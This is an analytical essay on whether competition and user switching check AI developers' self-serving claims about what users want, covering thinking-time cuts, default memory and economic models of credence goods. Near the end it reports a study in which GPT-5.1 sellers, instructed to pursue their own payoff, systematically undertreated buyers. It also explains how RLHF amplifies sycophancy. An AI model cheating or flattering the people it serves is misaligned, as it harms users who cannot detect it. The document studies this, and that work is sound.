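# Whether Market Competition and User Exit Discipline Self-Serving Claims About What Users Want

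## What a self-serving claim about user preferences is

The developer of an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini decides in advance, for millions of people at once, how much computation to spend on an answer, what to remember about the person asking and when to recommend something. Each decision rests on a view of what users want, and acting on some of these views also makes or saves the developer money. A self-serving preference claim is a developer's statement or built-in assumption that users want something, where acting on it also benefits the developer. Such a claim may be true or false. A café that opens early because commuters want coffee is right about what they want and also profits from it. A common reply to worries about such claims is that a firm that misjudges its users will lose them to rivals.

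OpenAI made a claim of this kind in January 2026, when it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on questions. GPT-5.2 Thinking is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, so someone who picks it from ChatGPT's menu has asked for a slower and more careful reply. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the reason for the cut: "we observed users prefer faster responses". OpenAI shortened the standard setting again on February 3. The January change had also shortened the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more thinking, but OpenAI called this unintentional and reversed it on February 4, after about three and a half weeks. The entry describes a balance between quality and speed and does not mention cost. But the intermediate steps use computing power, and a subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays the same for ten seconds of thinking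 as for sixty, so OpenAI keeps the saving. OpenAI may well be right about what most users prefer, but the notes don't show how much the saving influenced its decision.

In October 2025, Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the content and ads on its platforms (Meta, 2025). It justified the change by saying that "many people expect their interactions to make what they see more relevant". Someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for hiking boots. Meta cited no survey, and people can expect something they don't want. The example also treats two preferences as one, since a person could welcome the trail posts and dislike the ads. Meta excluded some topics from ad targeting, including health, religion and political views, and pointed to its ad controls under the heading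 "You're in Control". The news site The Keyword reported that the change had no opt-out.

Google makes its claim about what users want through a default setting. Gemini can draw on a user's past chats to learn preferences. Google first gave this feature to paying subscribers in 2025, and it began to reach free users outside Europe in February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026). Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, written for Canadian users, states that the setting is "on by default to help Gemini give you more relevant" answers. The default also benefits Google. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that an assistant which has learned about someone over years keeps them as a user because it serves them better. OpenAI's defaults suggest that user preference is only part of the explanation, since ChatGPT's memory was on by default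 everywhere except the EU and some other European countries, according to BGR. Privacy law is a likelier reason for that exception than a sharp difference between what Europeans and everyone else want remembered.

### How a preference model is built

A preference model is whatever an assistant uses to predict what a user wants. One common form is the reward model, which a developer trains on ratings. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a numerical score r to answers so that the scores reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible. In the widely used Bradley-Terry version, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

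P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

The developer next trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the idealised case, the trained assistant gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(β·r), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. This training can considerably amplify mild preferences. Suppose that raters choose the shorter of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, and that the original model produced short and long answers equally often. The trained assistant will give the short answer 60% of the time if β is 1, 77% if β is 3 and 88% if β is 5. Shapira and colleagues worked out the effect for sycophancy,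 an assistant's tendency to flatter users or favour what they already believe, but their basic result applies to any trait that is more common among high-scoring answers. They also trace the bias to the raters, showing that when raters systematically favour agreement, the learned score does too.

Besides ratings, developers use A/B tests and usage metrics as evidence of what users want. In an A/B test, a company gives two randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. OpenAI's release notes cite "ongoing experiments" as the reason for its changes to default thinking time. Usage metrics come from users' ordinary activity. SemiAnalysis quotes OpenAI as saying that the component of GPT-5 that chose between fast and slow models was trained on signals including how often users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were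 measurably correct.

A stored profile describes one user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the profile's possible sources. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes a newer version that creates and revises the profile without being asked and does not let users see all of it.

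With any of these methods, the developer still has to decide whose opinion counts, and that decision can change the result. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default "effort" in Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software, from high to medium. This setting governs how long the model thinks. Users soon reported that the tool seemed less intelligent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company then added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to find and change, and most users still kept medium. Their behavior suggested that they preferred medium, while the complaints suggested that the change was a mistake. On April 7, Anthropic sided with the complaints, restored the higher default and called the change "the wrong tradeoff". Both kinds of evidence are weak here, because people who keep a default may like it or may never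 have thought about it, and people who complain about a coding tool are likely to be its heaviest users.

Within about four months, OpenAI presented both relief from choosing and more choosing as good for users. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router sent each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) told users that they "don't need to choose the 'right' model". In December, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, who would now get the fast model unless they selected the reasoning model by hand. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that the change was "to maximize choice".

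The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives figures that help to explain the reversal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the router raised the share of free users reaching reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Reasoning models cost more to run and can take minutes to answer. A source familiar with the matter said that the router had reduced daily active users, a figure by which OpenAI judges its success. OpenAI said that feedback from free and Go users favoured the standard chat. A company that judged the router by correct answers to hard questions could have kept it after the same experiment.

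Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes the December change as a way to save money, though that is the reporter's inference. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers. That fits the inference, because those customers pay for more of what they use, but it also fits OpenAI's account if paying customers ask harder questions and are more willing to wait. The router's launch counts somewhat against the most cynical reading of the episode. The Decoder reported that some users suspected at the time that OpenAI was using the router to send costly requests to cheaper models, but by Altman's figures, it gave far more people the expensive ones.

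### The weight on the developer's benefit

The remaining discretion lies in how much the developer's own gain counts. One can write a developer's choice among possible designs as picking the design with the highest value of

user benefit + λ × developer benefit

where user benefit is the developer's estimate, developer benefit covers revenue earned and costs avoided, and λ (lambda) is the weight on it. With λ at zero the developer builds whatever it believes is best for users. As λ grows, the assistant comes to resemble what Kapoor and colleagues call a platform agent, one that a company designs to act in its own interests while it stands between users and everything they do online. They contrast it with an "agent advocate", which acts only for its user.

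The expression is a simplification, and λ need not exist as a number in anyone's code. A company can set this weight without discussing it, by judging its product teams on daily active users or by limiting the computing power each free account gets. Users see the resulting design but not the weight behind it.

It is hard to tell from a developer's product and announcements whether its claim about user preferences is self-serving or mistaken. Suppose an assistant has a slow setting worth 10 units to a typical user and a fast setting worth 8, and the fast setting saves the developer 3. A developer that knows these values will choose the fast setting if λ, the weight it gives its own savings relative to user value, is above two thirds. A developer with λ at zero will also choose it if its tests have wrongly valued the fast setting at 11. Both developers will release the same product and announce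 that users prefer faster responses.

### Error, motive and pretext

A developer can make a false self-serving claim in three ways. In an honest error, it tries to serve users but measures their preferences badly. In a motivated error, it believes the claim, but the benefit to itself has biased its estimate. For example, it might act immediately on a test that favours the cheaper setting but recheck one that favours the more expensive setting. In a knowing pretext, it knows that users would prefer something else but still gives their supposed preference as its reason.

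Press reports are a poor basis for telling self-serving claims about user preferences from honest errors, even when many decisions are compared. Honest errors should cost a company money about as often as they save it, but users seldom protest when they get more than they wanted, so the misreadings that reach the press lean towards cuts whatever their cause.

The Claude Code episode shows how little an outsider can establish about a company's motives. Boris Cherny, who leads the product, said that Anthropic had lowered the default because users complained that Claude consumed too many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Anthropic later put more emphasis on delays long enough to make the interface seem frozen. Critics suspected a shortage of computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, found some circumstantial support for that suspicion in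 recent outages, stricter usage limits at peak hours and fewer large data-centre deals than some rivals had signed. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Anthropic denied the change was linked to a shortage.

All of these accounts could be partly true. Subscribers did have reason to want fewer tokens per task, but partly because Anthropic limits how much they can use, so the preference it cited in its defence was to some degree a product of its own rationing. The reversal after 34 days does not show which account is right, because a firm would have had reason to reverse whether it had made an honest mistake or been caught in a pretext.

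### Why competition looks like the answer

Competition is appealing because it can discipline a self-serving claim without anyone having to establish the firm's motive. If users leave, a firm that misread them honestly learns that its measurements are wrong. A firm whose error was motivated has a reason to re-examine a conclusion it liked, because that conclusion is no longer profitable. A firm that used the claim as a pretext stops profiting from it, provided that enough users leave. Regulators don't need to inspect λ, and users don't need to know that it exists. The threat of losing users can have the same effect before anyone leaves, if the firm foresees the loss.

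The argument relies on exit, which means leaving a provider by cancelling, switching or ceasing to use it. Voice means complaining or campaigning for change instead of leaving. Claude Code's users tried both. Several told Fortune (2026) or said publicly that they had cancelled their subscriptions, while a widely shared analysis, apparently by a senior AI director at the chipmaker AMD, detailed how the tool's behaviour had changed and called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic credited users who sent in feedback and reproducible examples with helping it find the faults, so voice certainly helped, but it is hard to say how much the cancellations added.

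For exit to correct a self-serving claim, five things have to happen:

1. Users notice that the assistant is acting on a wrong view of what they want.
2. They mind enough to do something about it.
3. A rival offers an assistant that is better for them, taking the misreading into account.
4. They can move to it at a cost in money, time, stored data and habit that they will accept.
5. The firm they leave understands why they left, and changes the claim that drove them away.

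The correction fails if any step fails, and modest losses at each step compound. If seven in ten affected users got past each of the first four steps, and the steps were independent, only 24 in 100 would leave. The firm would still have to work out why they left, when other customers cancelled that same month because of the price, a new job or a rival's latest model.

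## The argument that competition punishes such claims

The oldest reason for trusting exit is that nobody, including the firm, knows in advance what customers want. In a lecture first given in German in 1968, the economist Friedrich Hayek (2002) described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. He compared it to a sporting event or an exam, which would be absurd to hold if we already knew the result. He argued that economists go wrong when they start from a fixed list of goods and the demand for them, because competition is how people find out which things are worth making and how urgently others want them.

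On this view, no panel of raters can settle whether people want an assistant to think for ten seconds or sixty, and many users could not say themselves. Hayek was writing mostly about what producers know, such as skills that someone uses well but could not list for a government agency. The point also applies to tastes, since a person may be unable to describe the assistant she wants but still recognise it when she tries two. If one developer builds a faster assistant and another a more careful one, their customers' choices will show which developer was right, and for which users. Hayek likened this process to negative feedback, in which firms plan around what they expect people to buy and revise their plans when some of those expectations prove wrong.

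Hayek acknowledged that this proves little in any single case. To check whether competition had found the right answer, one would already need to know it, so he thought that nobody could verify the theory in the cases where it matters. One can only compare societies that rely on competition with those that don't, and he thought that history clearly favoured the former. He also accepted that a market does not ensure that the needs most people consider more important are met first. His theory does not predict whether users will make OpenAI lengthen ChatGPT's thinking time. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) uses the unpredictability that Hayek valued as an objection, arguing that if nobody can foresee what innovation will bring, its fast pace is ambiguous evidence that free markets serve the common good.

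### What a firm stands to lose

A firm that discovers what its users want may still decide not to provide it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep a promise about quality if no court enforces it. They were thinking of qualities like the taste of a hamburger, and an assistant's grasp of what someone wants is at least as hard to write into a contract. In their model, buyers can check quality only after they pay. A firm can therefore sell the cheapest version at full price once and keep the difference, but every buyer then hears about it, and the firm never again sells them anything whose quality they can't inspect beforehand.

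The firm has to compare a one-off gain with all the future profit that it would give up. Suppose, to simplify their version, that cheating does not change how much the firm sells. It earns a margin of m on each customer in every period while it is honest, and m + g in the one period in which it cheats. If the interest rate is r per period and the money arrives at the end of each period, honesty is worth m/r and cheating is worth (m + g)/(1 + r). Honesty pays if

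m > r × g

If a firm could save $10 per customer by cheating for a year, then at 5% interest it would stay honest as long as its yearly margin per customer was above 50 cents. This is the strongest form of the argument from competition. The firm in the model places no value on honesty, and its λ in the earlier expression could be arbitrarily high. It stays honest because cheating would lose it customers and the profit they bring.

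In the same model, a firm selling at the perfectly competitive price, which only just covers costs, has no future profit to protect, and Klein and Leffler conclude that it will always cheat. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality, so no firm supplies anything better. A firm stays honest if its price is somewhat above that level, or if it has made an investment, such as a brand, that it could not sell if its customers left. Users of AI assistants therefore need rivals to switch to, but they also need their developer to earn enough from them to want to keep them. A price war could leave every developer with little reason to keep its users honestly served, even if those users had plenty of alternatives.

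Klein and Leffler also assume that everyone hears about cheating by the next period and that nobody forgets it. They relax this in a footnote, noting that if news spreads imperfectly, or new buyers keep arriving who have not heard it, the firm gains more from cheating and needs a larger margin to stay honest. A fast-growing assistant has many users who never saw the earlier version. The model also does not cover credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them.

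### The comparison with regulators

Even if users are poor judges of what an assistant does for them, somebody else wouldn't necessarily judge better. In *Paternalism and Psychology*, Glaeser (2006) concludes that evidence of people's imperfect reasoning may strengthen the case for less government intervention, though other scholars had used it to argue for more. His premise is that people make larger mistakes when they have less reason to find out the truth, and when sellers gain more from persuading them or can do it more cheaply. A user has to live with a bad choice of assistant, but an official who chooses for her doesn't. She also has more reason to think hard when she buys than when she votes. And a company can persuade a handful of bureaucrats more cheaply than millions of consumers.

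Glaeser argues that any debate about paternalism must weigh private errors against public ones. Hayek similarly insisted on judging the market "from the bottom up", by comparing it with what other available methods could achieve. A regulator setting the default thinking time for GPT-5.2 would know no more than OpenAI about what users want. It would probably hear most from OpenAI and the heaviest users, and it would lose no customers if it chose badly.

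Glaeser's premises do not all favour the market in this case, though. He cites trial lawyers and firms' spending on advertising as evidence that suppliers can shape beliefs. If a misreading makes some answers slightly worse, each user has little reason to investigate, while the developer gains on every account. The developer also doesn't have to persuade millions of people one at a time, because a changed default reaches all of them at once. This removes much of the expense that his comparison with bureaucrats depends on.

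His argument is also strongest against a regulator who decides on users' behalf. A rule that made developers announce changes to their defaults, or let people take their stored data to a rival, would leave the decision with users and give them better information, which by his own reasoning should make their errors smaller.

### The deterrence threshold

Klein and Leffler's firm loses everyone when it cheats. A developer that misreads its users will lose only some of them, so it matters how many. Suppose that an assistant has N users and earns a margin of m a month on each, and that acting on a self-serving reading adds g per user per month. If a share s of the users leaves because of it, monthly profit changes from N × m to N × (1 − s) × (m + g). The reading pays as long as

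(1 − s)(m + g) > m, or equivalently s < g/(m + g)

The quantity g/(m + g) is the deterrence threshold, the share of users who must leave before a self-serving reading stops paying.

Suppose a developer earns $8 a month on each user and can add $1 by cutting the computation behind each answer. The change raises profit as long as fewer than 1/9 of users, or about 11%, leave because of it. Suppose also that 20% of users notice the change, half of those mind it, and 30% of those who mind leave. These figures are invented, but none is absurdly low, and together they mean that only 3% of users leave. If the developer starts with 1,000 users, its monthly profit rises from $8,000 to $8,730. The departures cost it $270 of the $1,000 it hoped to gain.

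A defender of competition can reply that these percentages are not fixed. A rival could earn $8 a month from each user it wins over, so it has a reason to tell them what they are missing. If its advertising raised the share who notice from 20% to 75%, then 11.25% of users would leave, which is just enough to make the practice unprofitable. This argument works only if the rival isn't making the same cut.

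Losing even a few users can also make the practice unprofitable if the developer has to abandon it early. Suppose each user would otherwise have stayed for 24 months, 3% leave immediately and permanently, and the developer has to abandon the practice after three months. Without the practice, it would have earned $192 per user over the two years. With it, the developer earns $195 from each of the 97% who stay, or about $189 per original user. The practice would have to run for about six months to make up for the lost users. The monthly threshold therefore understates the risk for a developer that expects a quick and embarrassing retreat, and is reliable only if the developer expects nobody to force one.

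The threshold rises as the margin falls. For the same $1 gain, it is 33% at a margin of $2 and 67% at a margin of 50 cents. As the margin approaches zero, the threshold approaches 100%, which matches Klein and Leffler's result that a firm with no future profit to protect will always cheat. Free users are the obvious example of a low margin, and a developer that loses money on them may not mind if some leave. However, they may later subscribe or see ads, and the margin should include the value of that chance. OpenAI's attention to daily active users suggests that it values free users at more than the revenue they bring in this month.

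The threshold depends on the margin on the users who leave, which may differ from the average. On a flat monthly fee, the heaviest users cost the most to serve, and they are also the most likely to notice when answers get worse. If they are the ones who cancel, the developer gives up less than $8 on each, and the true threshold is higher than 11%.

### Which errors survive

An error that brings the developer no gain has a threshold of zero, because every departure is a loss. If the reading in the example had added nothing to the margin, losing the same 3% of users would have cut monthly profit from $8,000 to $7,760. If it had cost the developer $1 per user, say because the assistant wrote long answers that nobody wanted, profit would have fallen to $7,000 even if everyone had stayed. The developer would have a reason to correct either mistake, though finding the cause might take time.

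This arithmetic is the same whatever the developer's motive, so competition no more punishes an honest error that saves money than it punishes a pretext. A sincere developer might still treat the 3% who left as evidence and reconsider, even though profit rose by $730, while a cynical one would carry on because of the extra profit.

This complicates the idea of competition as a discovery procedure. Suppose that a developer makes 100 mistaken readings of its users, all in good faith. Fifty happen to add $1 per user and fifty happen to cost $1, and each one, tried on its own, drives away 3% of users. The developer tests them all, keeps the fifty that raise profit, and discards the rest. Competition has helped users by removing half of the mistakes, but the remaining half are all self-serving, although nobody at the company intended that. The tests measured what users will put up with as well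 as what they want.

### Competition among providers with different aims

Recent work in game theory reaches a more hopeful conclusion by looking at the whole market instead of one firm. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a user can be well served when every available AI provider has aims that differ from hers. The user, called Alice in the paper, has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts that she doesn't know. The AI models have evidence about those facts. Each provider has its own reasons to care which action she takes, and commits in advance to a policy, which is a rule for how its model will respond at any point in a conversation.

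The result rests on the market alignment condition, which is the assumption that some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own. Write u(a, y) for how good action a is for Alice when the state of the world is y, and U₁ to U_k for the same quantity as each of the k providers sees it, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition holds with error ε if there are non-negative weights w₁ to w_k that sum to 1, and a constant c, such that

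|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. No single provider has to be close to her. Their departures from what she wants only have to cancel.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults diagnostic models made or sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours good treatment, other things being equal, but also favours its sponsor's drug. Suppose that there are two drugs, that a certain patient would do better on drug A, and that each company adds 0.3 to the value of its own product:

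| Value of prescribing | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| To the doctor | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| To company A | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| To company B | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two companies | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Company B would steer this patient to the worse drug. But the average of the two companies' values for each drug is 0.15 above the doctor's own, so the drugs stay in the same order as in her ranking, and ε is zero. The cancellation depends on each bias belonging to only one company. A bias shared by all providers would not cancel, however many there were. The average would also be biased towards prescribing a drug if the patient might do best with none.

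The paper's sixth theorem covers a user, Alice, who evaluates all the providers and then deals only with the one that serves her best, much as an employer might sign a contract after a trial period. In every Nash equilibrium, where no provider could do better by changing its own policy alone, Alice gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned provider would have given her.

Suppose that half of the doctor's patients do better on drug A and half on drug B, with the two drugs' values swapped between the groups. She uses company B's model, which recommends drug B to everybody, so her patients get an average value of 0.6, when honest advice would give them 0.7. Company A can win her over by offering an honest model, which raises its payoff from 0.60 to 0.85 because half of the patients then get its drug. Company B's payoff falls from 0.90 to 0.85, but it can't prevent the change. The original situation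 was therefore not an equilibrium.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose that Alice's utility is more than 2ε below what a perfectly aligned provider would give her. Any provider could then attract her by adopting the policy that such a provider would use. In equilibrium, this switch would not raise any provider's payoff, so it cannot raise the weighted average of their payoffs. That average matches Alice's utility to within ε both before and after the switch, so she can gain at most 2ε from it, which contradicts the supposition. The proof requires that suitable weights exist, but nobody in the market needs to know them.

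### How often the condition holds

Providers might meet the condition because they sell competing products, as the drug companies do, or because each tries to match the user's aims and misses in its own way. In the second case, independent errors average out, but the paper's guarantee holds only in a large market. For a problem with ten possible actions and ten states of the world, its formula requires 415 providers for a 95% chance that their simple average comes within 0.1 of the user's aims. This is a worst-case bound, and a well-chosen weighted average could require far fewer providers.

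The paper's experiments give some indirect support. In one, GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios under a single prompt, which stood in for the user, and under 100 rewordings of it, which stood in for providers. The best weighted average of the rewordings had about 52% less squared error than the best single rewording. When the target was people's average ratings of films, the reduction was about 71%. However, a hundred prompts to the same model are a poor substitute for competing companies, and none of the simulated providers stood to earn anything from its answers. In the survey data, which are more persuasive, weighted combinations of nine language models' answers matched individual Americans' opinions better than any single model's answers did, though those models were not competing for users either.

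Collina and colleagues also simulated the selection game with up to five or six providers. Alice always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and in most cases she did considerably better with two providers than with one. If that carried over to real markets, a few developers would be enough for users to benefit.

Variety alone is not enough, because providers also have to respond to one another. The paper shows this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, whose aims add up exactly to hers. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway, and the defence reveals only as much as helps its side. Even after combining the two accounts, the judge scores 5/3 on average, compared with 2 under full information. Developers with offsetting biases could fail their users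 in the same way if each designed its assistant as though users had no alternative.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Alice, the user in the theorem, sees every provider's policy and correctly works out how well each would serve her. She draws the right conclusions from the models' responses and can switch providers without losing anything. The theorem therefore assumes that users notice a misreading and can leave because of it, which are two of the things an argument from exit has to establish. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and add that the providers' equilibrium may be too hard to compute for them to reach it in practice.

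The providers in the model want to influence what Alice does, and they gain nothing from the sale itself. A drug company benefits when she prescribes its drug, even if she used a rival's AI model to decide. This assumption fits Meta's use of AI chats to target ads fairly well, because advertisers care what people buy. It does not fit OpenAI's cut in thinking time, because the saving depends on how much computation an answer uses, not on what the user does with it, and the model does not include such costs. Adding payment for being chosen would not necessarily weaken the result, because providers that Alice had passed over would have another reason to make her a better offer if the payment exceeded the cost of serving her well.

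The assumption that providers commit to a policy before Alice chooses is harder to defend. It treats an assistant as a fixed set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. But in early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both changed how long their models thought without releasing a new model, after the affected users had already chosen. Once a provider can do that, we have to ask, as Klein and Leffler did, what stops it from winning a user with a good policy and then giving her one that costs less to run. Their answer was the margin the provider would lose if she left, but the theorem does not include that margin.

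### One policy for everyone or one for each user

The theorem also assumes that all users want the same thing. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* and compare two kinds of market. In a personalised market, each provider can set a different policy for each user, as with an assistant that has memory. In an anonymous market, each provider must offer everyone the same policy, as with a model that anybody can download.

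One version of the market alignment condition applies user by user. Each provider's aims must split into separate parts, one for each user's actions, and for every user some weighted combination of the providers' parts must come close to what she wants. Under this condition, every user in the personalised market does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what all the providers know. If one user were doing badly, some provider could gain by making her a better offer without changing how it treats anyone else.

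In the anonymous market, the same condition can leave all users badly off. A numerical version of the paper's example has two users, who each choose between picking one of ten options, worth 1 if correct, and abstaining for a guaranteed 0.15. A blind guess is worth only 0.1 on average, so users who learn nothing abstain. The first provider gains 1/3 if user 1 picks correctly and 2/3 if user 2 abstains, and the second provider has the opposite interests. If providers can use a separate policy for each user, the first informs user 1, the second informs user 2, and both users get 1. If each provider must use a single policy for both users, informing one also informs the other, which would lower the provider's payoff from 2/3 to 1/3. Both providers therefore stay silent, and each user gets 0.15.

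Silence is only one possible outcome. If both providers already disclosed everything, neither could gain by stopping, because users would rely on the other. An anonymous market can therefore serve people well, but this version of the condition doesn't guarantee that it will.

Collina and colleagues find a guarantee for anonymous markets under a stronger condition, in which each provider's aims are a weighted sum of its users' aims. The simplest case also requires a policy that is best for every user at once, such as telling them everything the provider knows. A provider that meets this condition may care more about some users than others, but every aim it has is shared by at least one of them. Most developers who would make a self-serving claim don't meet this condition. In the paper's tests on survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the errors were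 about 40% larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker one.

When a user with unusual preferences joins a personalised market, the existing users keep their guarantees. In an anonymous market, however, her arrival can give a provider a reason to withhold information from everyone.

These results lend some support to the claim that people benefit from an assistant that remembers them, even though the developer also benefits. But the proof requires that rivals can also offer each user the policy that suits her best. A rival that has never dealt with her lacks the profile her current assistant has built, so it may be unable to make that offer until she has switched.

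## Whether users can see what an assistant is optimising

A rival with a better assistant gains customers only if they can tell that it is better. Economists classify goods by how hard it is for buyers to judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a jacket, by inspecting it before paying, and an experience good, such as a bottle of wine, by consuming it. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A driver who pays for a new gearbox can tell that the car runs again, but not whether a cheaper repair would have been enough.

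Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, note that economists use the term "credence goods" for two situations. In the first, buyers can tell how much a purchase helped them but don't know which service they needed. In the second, they know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with organic food. Someone who asks an assistant a tax question may be in both situations, since she doesn't know how much thinking the question required and may never learn whether the answer was right.

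Some features of an assistant are much easier to judge than others. Users can check its price before buying, as with a search good, and judge its speed and tone by using it, as with an experience good. If it writes code that won't run, they find out as soon as they try it. When OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2, users could time the replies and see that they came sooner, but they couldn't see the answer the model would have given with more time.

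The preference model behind an assistant's answers is close to a credence good, a product whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. To know whether an assistant has judged her preferences correctly, a user would have to compare its answer with the one an equally capable assistant with no stake would have given, but she sees only the first. She can ask a second assistant, but if the two disagree, she won't know which is biased, and they may agree because they share a bias.

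Personalisation makes it harder for users to see what an assistant is optimising, because they learn less from comparing its answers. If two friends ask the same assistant for a hotel in Lisbon and get different recommendations, the cause could be their stored profiles, chance or a payment from one of the hotels. A careful customer who finds a problem with a standard product can warn everyone else who uses it, but what she finds in a personalised product is mostly evidence about her own account.

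### What competition did in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested how sellers behave in such a market by having 936 students trade in groups of four sellers and four buyers for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had an even chance of a small or a big problem, and only the seller learned which it was. An expensive service cost the seller 6 points and solved either problem, while a cheap service cost the seller 2 points and solved only the small one. A buyer whose problem was solved got 10 points minus the price, and a buyer who stayed out of the market got 1.6.

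Sellers could cheat by giving the cheap service to someone with a big problem (undertreatment), giving the expensive service to someone with a small problem (overtreatment), or providing the cheap service and charging for the expensive one (overcharging). At a price of 8, a seller earned 2 points by solving a big problem and 6 by undertreating it.

These forms of cheating have rough counterparts among AI assistants. A developer that charges a flat monthly fee gains from undertreatment, such as a quick answer to a hard question, while one that charges by the token gains from overtreatment, such as a long chain of reasoning about an easy one.

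The researchers tested all 16 combinations of four conditions. Competition let buyers choose among the four sellers instead of meeting one at random. Reputation let buyers recognise a seller they had used before, though they never learned how other buyers had fared. Verifiability required sellers to charge for the service they had provided, and liability required them to solve the problem. The table gives the main results, with efficiency measured as the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved.

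| Condition | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | impossible | 16% |
| Verifiability, competition and reputation | 93% | 36% | impossible | 46% |
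| Liability | 82% | impossible | 75% | 84% |

Competition brought more buyers into the market and cut the average price they paid from 7.1 points to 5.4. Undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, but the rise was not statistically significant, and Dulleck and colleagues conclude that competition neither reduced nor increased cheating overall. Buyers in the competitive market earned 1.2 points a round, less than they would have got by staying out.

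Low prices may be part of the reason. In trades under competition alone, sellers posted an average price of 5.7 points for the expensive service, which cost 6 to provide. At that price, they lost money whenever they gave it to someone who needed it. In regressions across all conditions, sellers who charged more for the expensive service undertreated less. This fits Klein and Leffler's argument that a firm needs a margin worth protecting before it will keep its promises.

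Reputation reduced overcharging but not undertreatment. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with Huck, Lünser and Tyran's experiments on experience goods, where buyers always found out about cheating and both reputation and competition helped considerably. In the credence market, a seller who gave everyone the cheap service still satisfied the half of her customers who had small problems, so her record with any one buyer could look good for several rounds.

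Among the markets without liability, competition worked best when combined with reputation and verifiability. Undertreatment was then 36%, compared with 60% under verifiability alone, and efficiency was nearly three times as high. This market is probably the closest match to ChatGPT, which is well known and normally shows users which model they have selected. But liability alone achieved far more, and it is hard to see how a court could enforce it for misread preferences. Dulleck and colleagues note that strict liability is difficult to impose even in medicine, because nobody can prove whether a patient is still in pain.

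Buyers in the experiment were better off than users of assistants in one respect, because they learned after every round whether their problem had been solved. This affected whether they bought again. In the groups without competition, reputation or liability, buyers traded in the next round 57% of the time after adequate service and 32% of the time after undertreatment. In other respects they were worse off. The student buyers had no reviews or news reports to go on, and sellers knew that the game would end after 16 rounds, while OpenAI expects to be selling ChatGPT for years. Some sellers also didn't need discipline, since 27% gave adequate service in every round even without safeguards.

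### Letting software do the choosing

If people are poor at spotting this kind of cheating, they might send an AI agent to shop for them. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, closely replicated the same market with GPT-5.1 playing every seller and buyer. They gave the sellers either no stated objective or one of three: to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the combined payoff of both. All the simulated markets had competition. The table shows how often sellers undertreated in markets without verifiability or liability, next to the students' figures from 2011.

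| Sellers | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% |

The sellers' instructions mattered far more than anything the buyers did, and even reversed the effect of reputation. When GPT-5.1 sellers had no stated objective, letting buyers recognise them raised the four buyers' combined income over 16 rounds from $103 to $184. When the sellers were told to pursue only their own payoff, it lowered that income from $160 to $55, below the $102 the buyers would have earned by never trading.

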